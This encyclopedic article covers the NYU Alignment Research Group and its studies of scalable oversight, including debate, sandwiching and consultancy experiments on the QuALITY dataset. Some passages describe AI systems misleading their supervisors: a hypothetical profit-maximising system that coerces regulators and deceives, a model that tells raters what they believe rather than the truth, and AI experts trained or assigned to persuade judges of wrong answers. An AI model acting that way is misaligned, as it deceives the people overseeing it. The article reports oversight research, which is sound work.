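# The NYU Alignment Research Group and its work on scalable oversight

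## Why the group was founded in 2022 and what it set out to do

The New York University (NYU) Alignment Research Group runs experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It mainly studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Sam Bowman, a professor of linguistics, data science and computer science, announced the group in 2022 while on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

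Bowman's announcement, a post on NYU's website titled *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, describes university labs as "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments", and the NYU Alignment Research Group is such a cluster rather than a separate institution. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.) The group's page lists the departments and labs it overlaps with, including the Center for Data Science and the linguistics department. Its job advert for 2023, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, offered at least $90,000 a year, membership of three existing NYU units and the use of about thirty high-end graphics processors "on a good day". That is too little computing power to train a leading language model, so the group has mostly studied how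 people use and judge models that companies built.

In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2023), a Stanford linguist and one of Bowman's former doctoral advisers, pressed Bowman on the word "alignment". Bowman answered that building a capable AI system involves two jobs: teaching the model how language and the world work, and then getting across to it what you want done. Alignment is the second job. Potts replied that this sounded like ordinary engineering under a strange name, and that the name hides the question of whose wishes the system should follow. Bowman partly agreed. Researchers in the area tend to leave that question to people who work on AI governance, and to treat steering a system at all as a separate technical problem. Bowman was not sure that this split is entirely sound, but the group works on the technical side.

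### Oversight when the rater cannot check the answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used technique for that second job. It trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Then they adjust the language model until its answers get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

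This procedure favors true answers only to the extent that raters do. Suppose raters compare a correct but hedged medical answer with a wrong but confident one, and pick the wrong one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4), and further training makes answers of that kind more common. Hiring more raters of the same sort does not help, since their choices would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

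Bowman raises a related worry in the NYU post about using RLHF to make models truthful. A model of the 2022 generation will probably learn something like "try to tell the truth", but a model with a good enough picture of its own situation might instead learn to say whatever its developers believe. The two behaviors get the same ratings when the developers are right, but the second gets better ratings when they are wrong.

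Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system reliably even when it outperforms its supervisors at the task. Julian Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that improves the report, or even tell whether it is correct.

One proposed solution is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the system the judge picks. In one of their examples, the systems debate where to go on holiday, with one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited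 passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether that last claim is true, rather than compare every possible destination.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time who checks a single written proof can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger. Debate helps because a full argument is a tree of claims and supporting claims that may be too large for anyone to read, but the judge only has to follow the single branch that the debaters reach by attacking each other's weakest steps.

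All this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If a false answer must rest on a false step somewhere, an able opponent can find the step and point to it. But the judge also has to recognise that the refutation is good, and a liar may be able to produce plausible falsehoods faster than an honest opponent can refute them. The theorem addresses neither difficulty, because it assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on the last step, so debate has to be tested with people.

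To do that, researchers need questions with known answers and a judge who cannot look up those answers. NYU researchers had already built a suitable dataset, QuALITY, to test machine reading. It consists of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and Bowman lists it among the NYU team's releases. The question writers had read each story in full, while people working against the clock could answer only about half of the questions. Showing the story to the debaters and hiding it from the judge creates an artificial expertise gap (a difference in knowledge or access to evidence between the experts and the judge), and experimenters can score the result against the answer key. Most of the group's oversight experiments use QuALITY.

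### Bowman's argument for the new group

The founding post dates from the summer of 2022 at the earliest, since Bowman mentions his sabbatical at Anthropic, which began then. His argument starts with the pace of progress. Models had reached human parity on most of the benchmarks that the field considered credible in 2018 or 2019, which surprised both Bowman and professional forecasters. Researchers were also making progress by accident. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could learn a task well from a handful of examples and was good at working through problems in written steps, though nobody had designed it for either. Companies still had reason to keep going, because past trends suggested that a larger model would gain some ability valuable enough to repay its cost, even if no one could predict which ability or what dangers would come with it.

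Bowman thinks it plausible that another decade or so of such progress would produce systems that behave like humans in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. Some of the dangers would then be larger versions of familiar ones. For example, a government could afford the equivalent of one censor or political strategist for every citizen. Other dangers come from systems that act on their own, writing plans, carrying them out and revising them as results come in.

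Such systems would probably be opaque, as deep learning models are by default, so their owners could end up with a system pursuing goals they could not meaningfully oversee. Bowman then argues that most simple goals become dangerous when a system pursues them hard enough, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. In Bowman's toy example, a system told to maximise the profit on a product does best by coercing customers into buying and by coercing or overpowering the regulators and managers who might stop it, using deception where it helps.

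Bowman reduces the argument to two conditions: the systems are competent enough, and they are too opaque for people to reliably audit or supervise their reasoning.

That reduction seems too quick to me, because the argument depends heavily on the step about goals, and Bowman gives it only a few lines. The step holds for a system that pursues a goal arbitrarily well. Whether training produces such single-minded systems is a separate question, and a competent, opaque system without that trait would be worrying in more ordinary ways. Bowman concedes that power-seeking and deception require a model to understand its situation and its operators fairly well, and that the models of 2022 showed no sign of such understanding. This was somewhat reassuring, but it also meant that researchers could not yet observe the behaviour they most wanted to prevent.

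Bowman sees two possible responses. One is to stop all research worldwide that could lead to powerful AI, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and give up most of the technology's benefits. The other is to ensure that people build and deploy such systems responsibly, which means finding techniques that work, getting every capable developer to use them, and governing the developers themselves. Bowman prefers the second and chooses to work on the technical part, because many of its open problems look like NLP research. Bowman estimated that a couple of hundred people were then doing such work, with about 0.1% as much funding as went into speeding up AI. In the post, Bowman also recommends jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, while admitting that some of the recommended labs were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the area.

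### A divided field

A year before the group was founded, Bowman (2021) complained in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that NLP researchers, tired of hype, often played down what their systems could do and so published false claims about the technology's limits. Bowman argued that this makes researchers less credible when they warn about present harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and leaves them unprepared for larger effects later on. For example, serious researchers still wrote that language models could not handle the word "not", often citing old or small models, when ten minutes with a current one would have shown otherwise.

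When Bowman shared a draft on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he said openly that he also aimed to introduce ordinary NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk. Conversations at conferences had suggested that a large majority of them either did not know the arguments or saw no connection with their own work.

In the 2023 interview, Potts raised the natural objection that flatly telling people a plan will not work may prevent real harm, even if it undersells the technology. Strangers write to him with plans like his made-up example of judging job applications with a model trained on film reviews. Bowman replied that the paper was about how researchers talk to one another, and that rigorous evidence against such a use is easy to produce without exaggeration. This seems right as far as it goes, but claims made among researchers also reach people outside research.

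*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which Bowman co-authored, measured the disagreement through a survey run in May and June 2022. It reported on the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
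| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

The organisers deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means. Respondents could also call a catastrophe "plausible" without thinking it likely. Others found the comparison to nuclear war too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so Michael and colleagues suspect that 36% understates serious concern.

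The sample was also skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where people were arguing heatedly about AGI. Even so, given these figures, it is hard to call Bowman's worries either fringe or settled opinion. Only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, whereas respondents had guessed that 47% would.

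*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* offers a little evidence of how machine-learning researchers received the founding post. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 of them and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. Bowman's post ranked third, roughly level with a talk by Gates. The sample is tiny, but the researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field, such as Bowman's.

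### The first projects

Bowman expected the plans to change, and described the opening projects as exploratory. They fell under five headings:

- **Debate and its relatives.** Besides debate, Bowman names amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up among copies of a model, and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them rate the next system. All of them use a model's abilities to strengthen human supervision before anyone can trust the model. Bowman thought them among the best-vetted strategies available, yet almost nobody had tested whether they work.
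- **Sandwiching**, an experimental design in which people must solve a task reliably with help from an unreliable model that has knowledge they lack.
- **How truthfulness generalises.** If developers train a model hard to be truthful on simple questions, and to state its confidence accurately, does it stay that way on difficult ones?
- **Stated reasoning.** A model can write out its steps before answering. The group wanted to know how far those steps can diverge from what the model actually does, and whether training can narrow the difference.
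- **How hard the problem is.** This included contests such as the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public call for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

The last of these, a prize led by Ethan Perez, an NYU graduate at Anthropic, produced an early and rather modest result. Bowman told Potts that it had been a long shot. The organisers gave several third-place awards, but no entry met the standard for first place, which was to reveal something important enough to change how people think about scaling.

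By its 2023 job advert, the NYU Alignment Research Group was describing its work as generally "scalable oversight and related problems". Bowman also wanted the group to stay in touch with both alignment researchers at companies and non-profits and mainstream NLP researchers, including those who study the present harms of language models. These two communities often argued online without listening to each other.

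### Members and money

About a dozen researchers signed on at the start, including a second professor as collaborating lead, research scientists and PhD students, along with an outside adviser. Bowman warned readers that not all of them would endorse everything in the post. Jacob Pfau, an early member, was a doctoral student in the group under Bowman and He He, another NYU professor, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* page. The page also says that in 2022 Pfau was looking for experiments showing that language models fail to generalise honestly. Julian Michael, the survey's first author, also worked at NYU as a research scientist, with a special interest in debate, according to Michael's NYU profile.

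Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treats advanced AI as a potential source of catastrophe, funded the group's first project, which was modelled on debate. In one recorded grant, it recommended $40,000 over three years, through the non-profit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for Bowman to develop a dataset and methods for alignment research. Bowman and He He are also among the 23 researchers named as recipients in a much larger Open Philanthropy programme, worth $15,700,072 in all. Bowman is listed under "techniques for enhancing human feedback" and He He under truthful and honest AI. The average is about $680,000 per researcher, but Open Philanthropy doesn't list individual shares, which may have differed.

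Other money came from funders not particularly focused on catastrophic risks from AI. Bowman reports that Google and the US National Science Foundation's CAREER programme for early-career academics supported data collection.

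## Three experiments in 2022 on helping people judge answers they cannot check

Bowman co-wrote three studies in 2022 on whether people answer hard questions better with help they cannot fully trust. Two came mainly from NYU, in April and October, and tested written arguments for opposing answers. The third came from Anthropic in November and let people question a language model. All three used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the judges could see the stories but had too little time to read them.

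### One round of arguments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read each story in full and argue for one of two answers to a question about it. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotes from the story. Half of the arguments defended the wrong answer, and a writer's bonus was five times larger when one of those convinced a judge.

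One question asks what shows that Si Pond, a space pilot, is humble. The right answer is that he doesn't expect anyone to treat him as a celebrity in a fancy bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted lines in which Pond wants only a modest income and would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. The quotes are genuine, so a judge who hasn't read the story can't easily dismiss them.

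The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds with the story for each question. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes the writers' quotes as well, and sometimes both the quotes and the arguments. Guessing would score 50%. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

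Quotes helped judges, but adding arguments to them gave no further benefit. Half of the quotes came from writers who stood to gain by misleading the judge, so showing both sides' quotes was already a minimal form of debate, in which each side presented its best evidence without comment. The null result applies only to adding arguments to that evidence.

The judges did respond to the arguments, though not always for good reasons. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick the answer it supported, even though arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Neither using nor ignoring the arguments was associated with higher accuracy.

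Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments failed because the writers worked separately, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Lack of time is a less likely explanation, since judges in a pilot did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds, though two minutes may be too short. In the version of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, the debaters answer each other, so the study is weak evidence against it.

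A later study at Google DeepMind also found an advantage in showing people only the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from an AI fact-checker. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, showing people only its search results and quotes made them more accurate. Adding its explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. But even the search results and quotes alone stopped helping as people got better at the task.

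### A second round of arguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., October 2022) added the replies missing from the April study. New writers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) wrote counter-arguments to that study's arguments. The team tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the replies, and could abstain. For comparison, they also answered questions with only the story and quotes.

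Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With both rounds of arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Excluding abstentions, their accuracy was 81% without arguments and 78% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows no benefit from debate but doesn't establish that debate does harm. When the team changed the bonuses so that judges earned the most by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to 13–14%, with or without arguments.

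The questions seem a more likely reason than poor writing. On a question about a plain fact, the writer defending the correct answer could point to the relevant line, but on a question about something like a story's mood, both answers were partly defensible, so the worse one may have contained no error for an opponent to expose. The arguments themselves seem to have been well written. Members of the team read all the arguments for four stories and gave them average scores above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the argument they were meant to rebut.

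The null result does not rule out a gain of a few points, because there were only sixteen judges. The judges were also good at the task and had five minutes, access to the story and a set of relevant quotes, so they had limited need for help. Jain and colleagues interpret the NYU debate studies together as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. This fits the NYU group's 2023 experiment, in which debate helped judges who never saw the full story.

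### Sandwiching

QuALITY has an answer key, but many tasks for which people will want scalable oversight do not. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard to verify an oversight method on such tasks, since by definition people struggle to evaluate performance on them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then test whether the less capable group can get good work out of the model without the more capable group's help.

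In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a research plan and ran a simplified version. Bowman led the project while at Anthropic, which produced the paper with the data-labelling company Surge AI. It is not an NYU group paper, though the team used NYU's dataset and thanked Julian Michael for feedback.

The plan has three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most of what the task requires but doesn't reliably use it. The experts can judge the result properly but take no part until the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical text. The model has learned from a great deal of good medical research, but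 also from plenty of discredited research and uninformed posts.

In what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers use this comparison to improve the oversight method, and the non-experts start again. The goal is a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed in the inner loop on their first attempt. Nobody could run the outer loop on a model that outperforms every available expert.

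Bowman and colleagues relaxed the plan in two ways for their own experiment. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it, and they replaced the experts with answer labels from existing datasets. This made the experiment much cheaper, but it restricts the method to questions with settled answers and cannot show how much better the model would have done under expert supervision.

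### What people and the assistant achieved together

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Half of the experiment used QuALITY with a five-minute limit. The other half used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Surge AI recruited five participants for each dataset. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it, and could not search the web.

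The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. For the best model result, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a reward model picked the version to use.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
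| Model, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both datasets, a person with the assistant did far better than either a person alone or the best model result. On MMLU, however, the weighted vote of four unaided people matched the best model result, so the model outperformed the non-experts only when compared with them individually.

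The vote combines the participants' answers according to how sure they are. A participant who picks an answer with 60% confidence gives it a probability of 0.60 and splits the remaining 0.40 equally among the other three answers. For each answer, the researchers multiply the four participants' probabilities, and the answer with the largest product wins.

Suppose one participant picks A with 80% confidence, two pick B with 42%, and the last gives every answer 25%. The product for A is 0.80 × 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.25, or about 0.0075. For B it is 0.067 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.0029. A wins, although more people chose B. If the two supporters of B had been 60% sure, B would have won. Multiplying treats the judgements as independent, which is doubtful when all the participants have questioned the same assistant and may have heard the same mistake.

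Participants worked out ways to question the assistant. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on simple facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and background before showing it the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. In one conversation about a restriction on how buyers could divide farmland, a participant had the assistant explain several legal terms separately, then cleared its memory and asked the full question. Both methods gave the correct answer, "negative covenant". On QuALITY, participants asked for quotes and searched the story to check that they were real.

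Another popular technique was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and clear the assistant's memory between questions. This can reveal when a model contradicts itself, but not when it is consistently wrong. One participant used it on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The assistant said it wasn't authoritarian leadership, and the participant chose democratic leadership. According to the answer key, the correct answer was authoritarian leadership.

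### How well the result holds up

Each average covers only four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each group of five. Without the assistant, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model. Excluding them is defensible because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but it also removes people whom the assistant might not have helped. With them included, people working alone would have averaged about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

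The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question. There is little sign that this raised scores, which improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it made the test easier in another way, by letting participants find out which of their techniques worked. People supervising a model that knows more than anyone else would not have that information to help them decide when to trust a technique.

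The most serious problem is overconfidence. On MMLU, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY it did so on 89 questions, and 12% were wrong. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on MMLU, and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY, were therefore made at the highest confidence, so anyone who double-checked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the errors. On MMLU, participants' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with the assistant than without it. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%.

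Bowman and colleagues accept that the method is not good enough for high-stakes use. Their main claim is that researchers can already study scalable oversight with existing models and datasets, and the experiment supports that.

### Later uses and criticisms

The most direct challenge came from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them talk to an OpenAI model whose direct answers were right 75% of the time. Participants scored 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better to accept its direct answers. Reading the model's arguments for both options beforehand didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model's direct answer was wrong.

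In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI answer to each of 48 questions and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. They scored 74%, or 73% if the AI also suggested what to look up. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help scored 73%. After researching, people who had seen an AI answer were more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original conversations to explain why Bowman's participants beat their model. On MMLU, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. A replication dataset showed the same pattern more strongly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The message counts are weak evidence for this, because harder questions would produce both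 longer conversations and more mistakes.

A rough calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. If people either know an answer or guess blindly among the four options, participants who scored 57.2% alone on MMLU knew about 43% of the answers. If they left the other 57% to the model, and it answered 57.2% of those correctly, the pair would score about 76%, close to the actual 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, against an actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link on QuALITY between the length of a conversation and accuracy. The model would probably do worse on questions that people find hard, so these estimates may be too high. But on MMLU, cross-examining the model may have added very little to what participants gained by knowing when to defer to it. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer every question their supervisors can.

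Other researchers have taken sandwiching beyond multiple-choice questions. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied it to people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. Their system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to pick or rank options, or to answer "don't know". When GPT-5 wrote the specification, the result met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure rose from 36% to 55%.

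In these main tests, however, one language model played the user and another graded the result. Zhou and colleagues checked both against people on a smaller scale, but a simulated user with the full list of requirements may not get tired or misled as a person would. Methods of this kind also remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.

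Sandwiching also needs experts who can settle whether the non-experts succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts in AI safety research will often disagree about hard judgements, such as how much evidence an experiment provides about whether a model is scheming. Splitting the work into smaller questions still helps if each is easier to judge than the whole, but some will have no agreed answer to grade against.

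## Longer debates with people and then with trained models, 2023 to 2026

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed most of the conditions that might have caused the 2022 null results. They hid the story from the judge, let the debaters respond to each other for as many rounds as the judge wanted, and let the judge ask questions. All seven authors worked at NYU, and Bowman also held a position at Anthropic.

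### The 2023 protocol

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The debates used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, with the choices reduced to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Because the plots were invented, general knowledge helped judges little. In 91% of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

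The judge begins by stating how likely each answer seems. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Next, the judge comments or asks a question, debater A replies, and debater B replies, repeating until the judge ends the debate. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotes from the story. The software highlights genuine quotes, so debaters can quote selectively but cannot invent quotes.

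The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 90% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. A judge who ends at 90% on the wrong answer after the same number of rounds, leaving 10% for the correct one, scores about −3.42. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. With a logarithmic score, judges do best over many debates by stating the probabilities they believe.

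Judges lost points for extra rounds because debaters with unlimited time could reveal the whole story and close the expertise gap. The penalty was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure should continue if another round was likely to raise that to 92%. The judge's expected score would then rise from −0.47 to −0.40, a gain of 0.07 against a penalty of 0.05 for the round. Debaters had no such penalty, and their score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. Everyone earned an hourly wage whatever the result, and the scores only determined places on a leaderboard.

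For comparison, Michael and colleagues invented consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The consultant gets twice the space per round, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a rater also depends on one source that may have learned to persuade rather than inform.

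### Results and mistakes

The researchers ran both formats with people as the experts and again with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The judges were always human.

| Experts and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
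| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Because some questions were arguable or had a wrong answer key, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect method would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. Judges also saw less of the story in debates, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancy.

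The judges look much worse on the scores in the last column. In three of the four conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by answering 50% at the start and ending the debate there. The best score, −0.89, is still poor for someone who is right 84% of the time, since a judge who answered 84% in every debate would have scored about −0.75 after the penalties. The difference comes from overconfidence. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

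Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4 was worse at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because catching it in an obvious falsehood was enough for them to reject its answer. It was also a weak debater, and 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

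Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. This is the pattern one would want from an oversight method for stronger systems, but neither change is significant by itself, and student debaters differ from GPT-4 in ways other than skill.

Michael and colleagues also reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer did not use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 33% the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could reply. One debater with the correct answer lied, thinking it would help. In consultancy, the most common problem (52%) was that a dishonest consultant withheld the decisive evidence from the judge.

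Michael and colleagues infer that as experts become more skilled, debate should improve and consultancy should get worse. The inference about debate is less certain. Better debaters would overlook less evidence, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. The sample is also small, since 46% of these debates is only about eleven.

### How far the comparison holds

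The researchers introduced the four conditions in stages. Debates began in February 2023, consultancy in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the participants changed during that time. By the time of the consultancies, people knew the platform well but were new to the format. In a statistical model that allows for differences between judges, the difference between human debate and human consultancy is still statistically significant (p = 0.0487), but a few different verdicts could have raised the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

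Six of the nineteen participants were also researchers on the project. The platform hid who was playing which role but could not hide whether a session was a debate or a consultancy, so people who hoped debate would win knew which format they were using. There is no sign that this affected the result, but a replication with only outside participants would be more convincing.

The 84% does not overturn the null results of 2022. In those studies the judges could search the story themselves, and debate had to improve on the accuracy of readers who already had the text and both sides' quotes. Without help, a judge in 2023 knew nothing about the story and would have scored 50%, so almost any honest evidence was an improvement. The comparison with consultancy is more informative, but debate differs from consultancy in two ways. It adds an opponent who can expose a lie, and it shows the judge evidence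 for both answers. In the first 2022 study, the quotes alone helped judges as much as the quotes with arguments did. No condition in 2023 showed the judge both sides' quotes without the arguments, so the experiment does not show whether the arguing mattered.

### The dispute over consultancy

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) criticized consultancy as a baseline and argued that researchers should instead let the expert choose a side and train it to be as convincing as possible. Roger thought this was usually a more effective way to get answers from an untrusted expert, and so a harder baseline for debate to beat. If true answers are easier to argue for, even an expert with bad intentions earns the most reward by defending them.

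Roger even describes cases where this beats debate. Suppose the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies a great deal at random. In a debate, each answer would then win about half the time. An expert who cannot predict the judge's reactions, but knows that the true answer is more convincing on average, will choose it every time.

One of the debate experimenters replied under the post that the 50/50 assignment was meant to make methods comparable, not to be a practical way to get answers. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, and the experiment doesn't measure supervision. The experimenter added that a model trained through debate would also choose its own answer, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and open debate. Another commenter disputed the premise that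 truth is more convincing. Someone with no mathematics might accept an argument that √3 is rational if they heard no other, and would see the problem only when they could compare it with an opposing argument.

Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. That seems the right use for it, because comparing debate with consultancy measures how much an opponent helps against an expert who lies half the time, but not whether a company should replace its current training method with debate.

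Google DeepMind ran both kinds of comparison with AI models as judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the experts had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when nothing was hidden. When the experts could choose their answers, judges accepted wrong ones less often with debate than with consultancy.

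### Training a model to debate

The original proposal requires models trained to debate, and GPT-4 had no such training. A halfway step is to have a model write many speeches and keep the most persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, including Bowman, did this on QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with up to sixteen candidates per speech. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges without access to the story reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% without it. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

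The low figure without debate is partly an artifact. As Michael explained in the 2024 talk, the AI judge in that work believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and a judge who always agrees with a consultant is right exactly half the time. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier attempt at real training, which used self-play and a specially trained judge but produced no significant gain in accuracy.

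Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested debate again at NYU in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human verdicts from the two earlier QuALITY projects, which made it less easily misled and better calibrated. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading labs' models. It was first trained on transcripts of earlier debates to learn the format, and then trained by debating itself.

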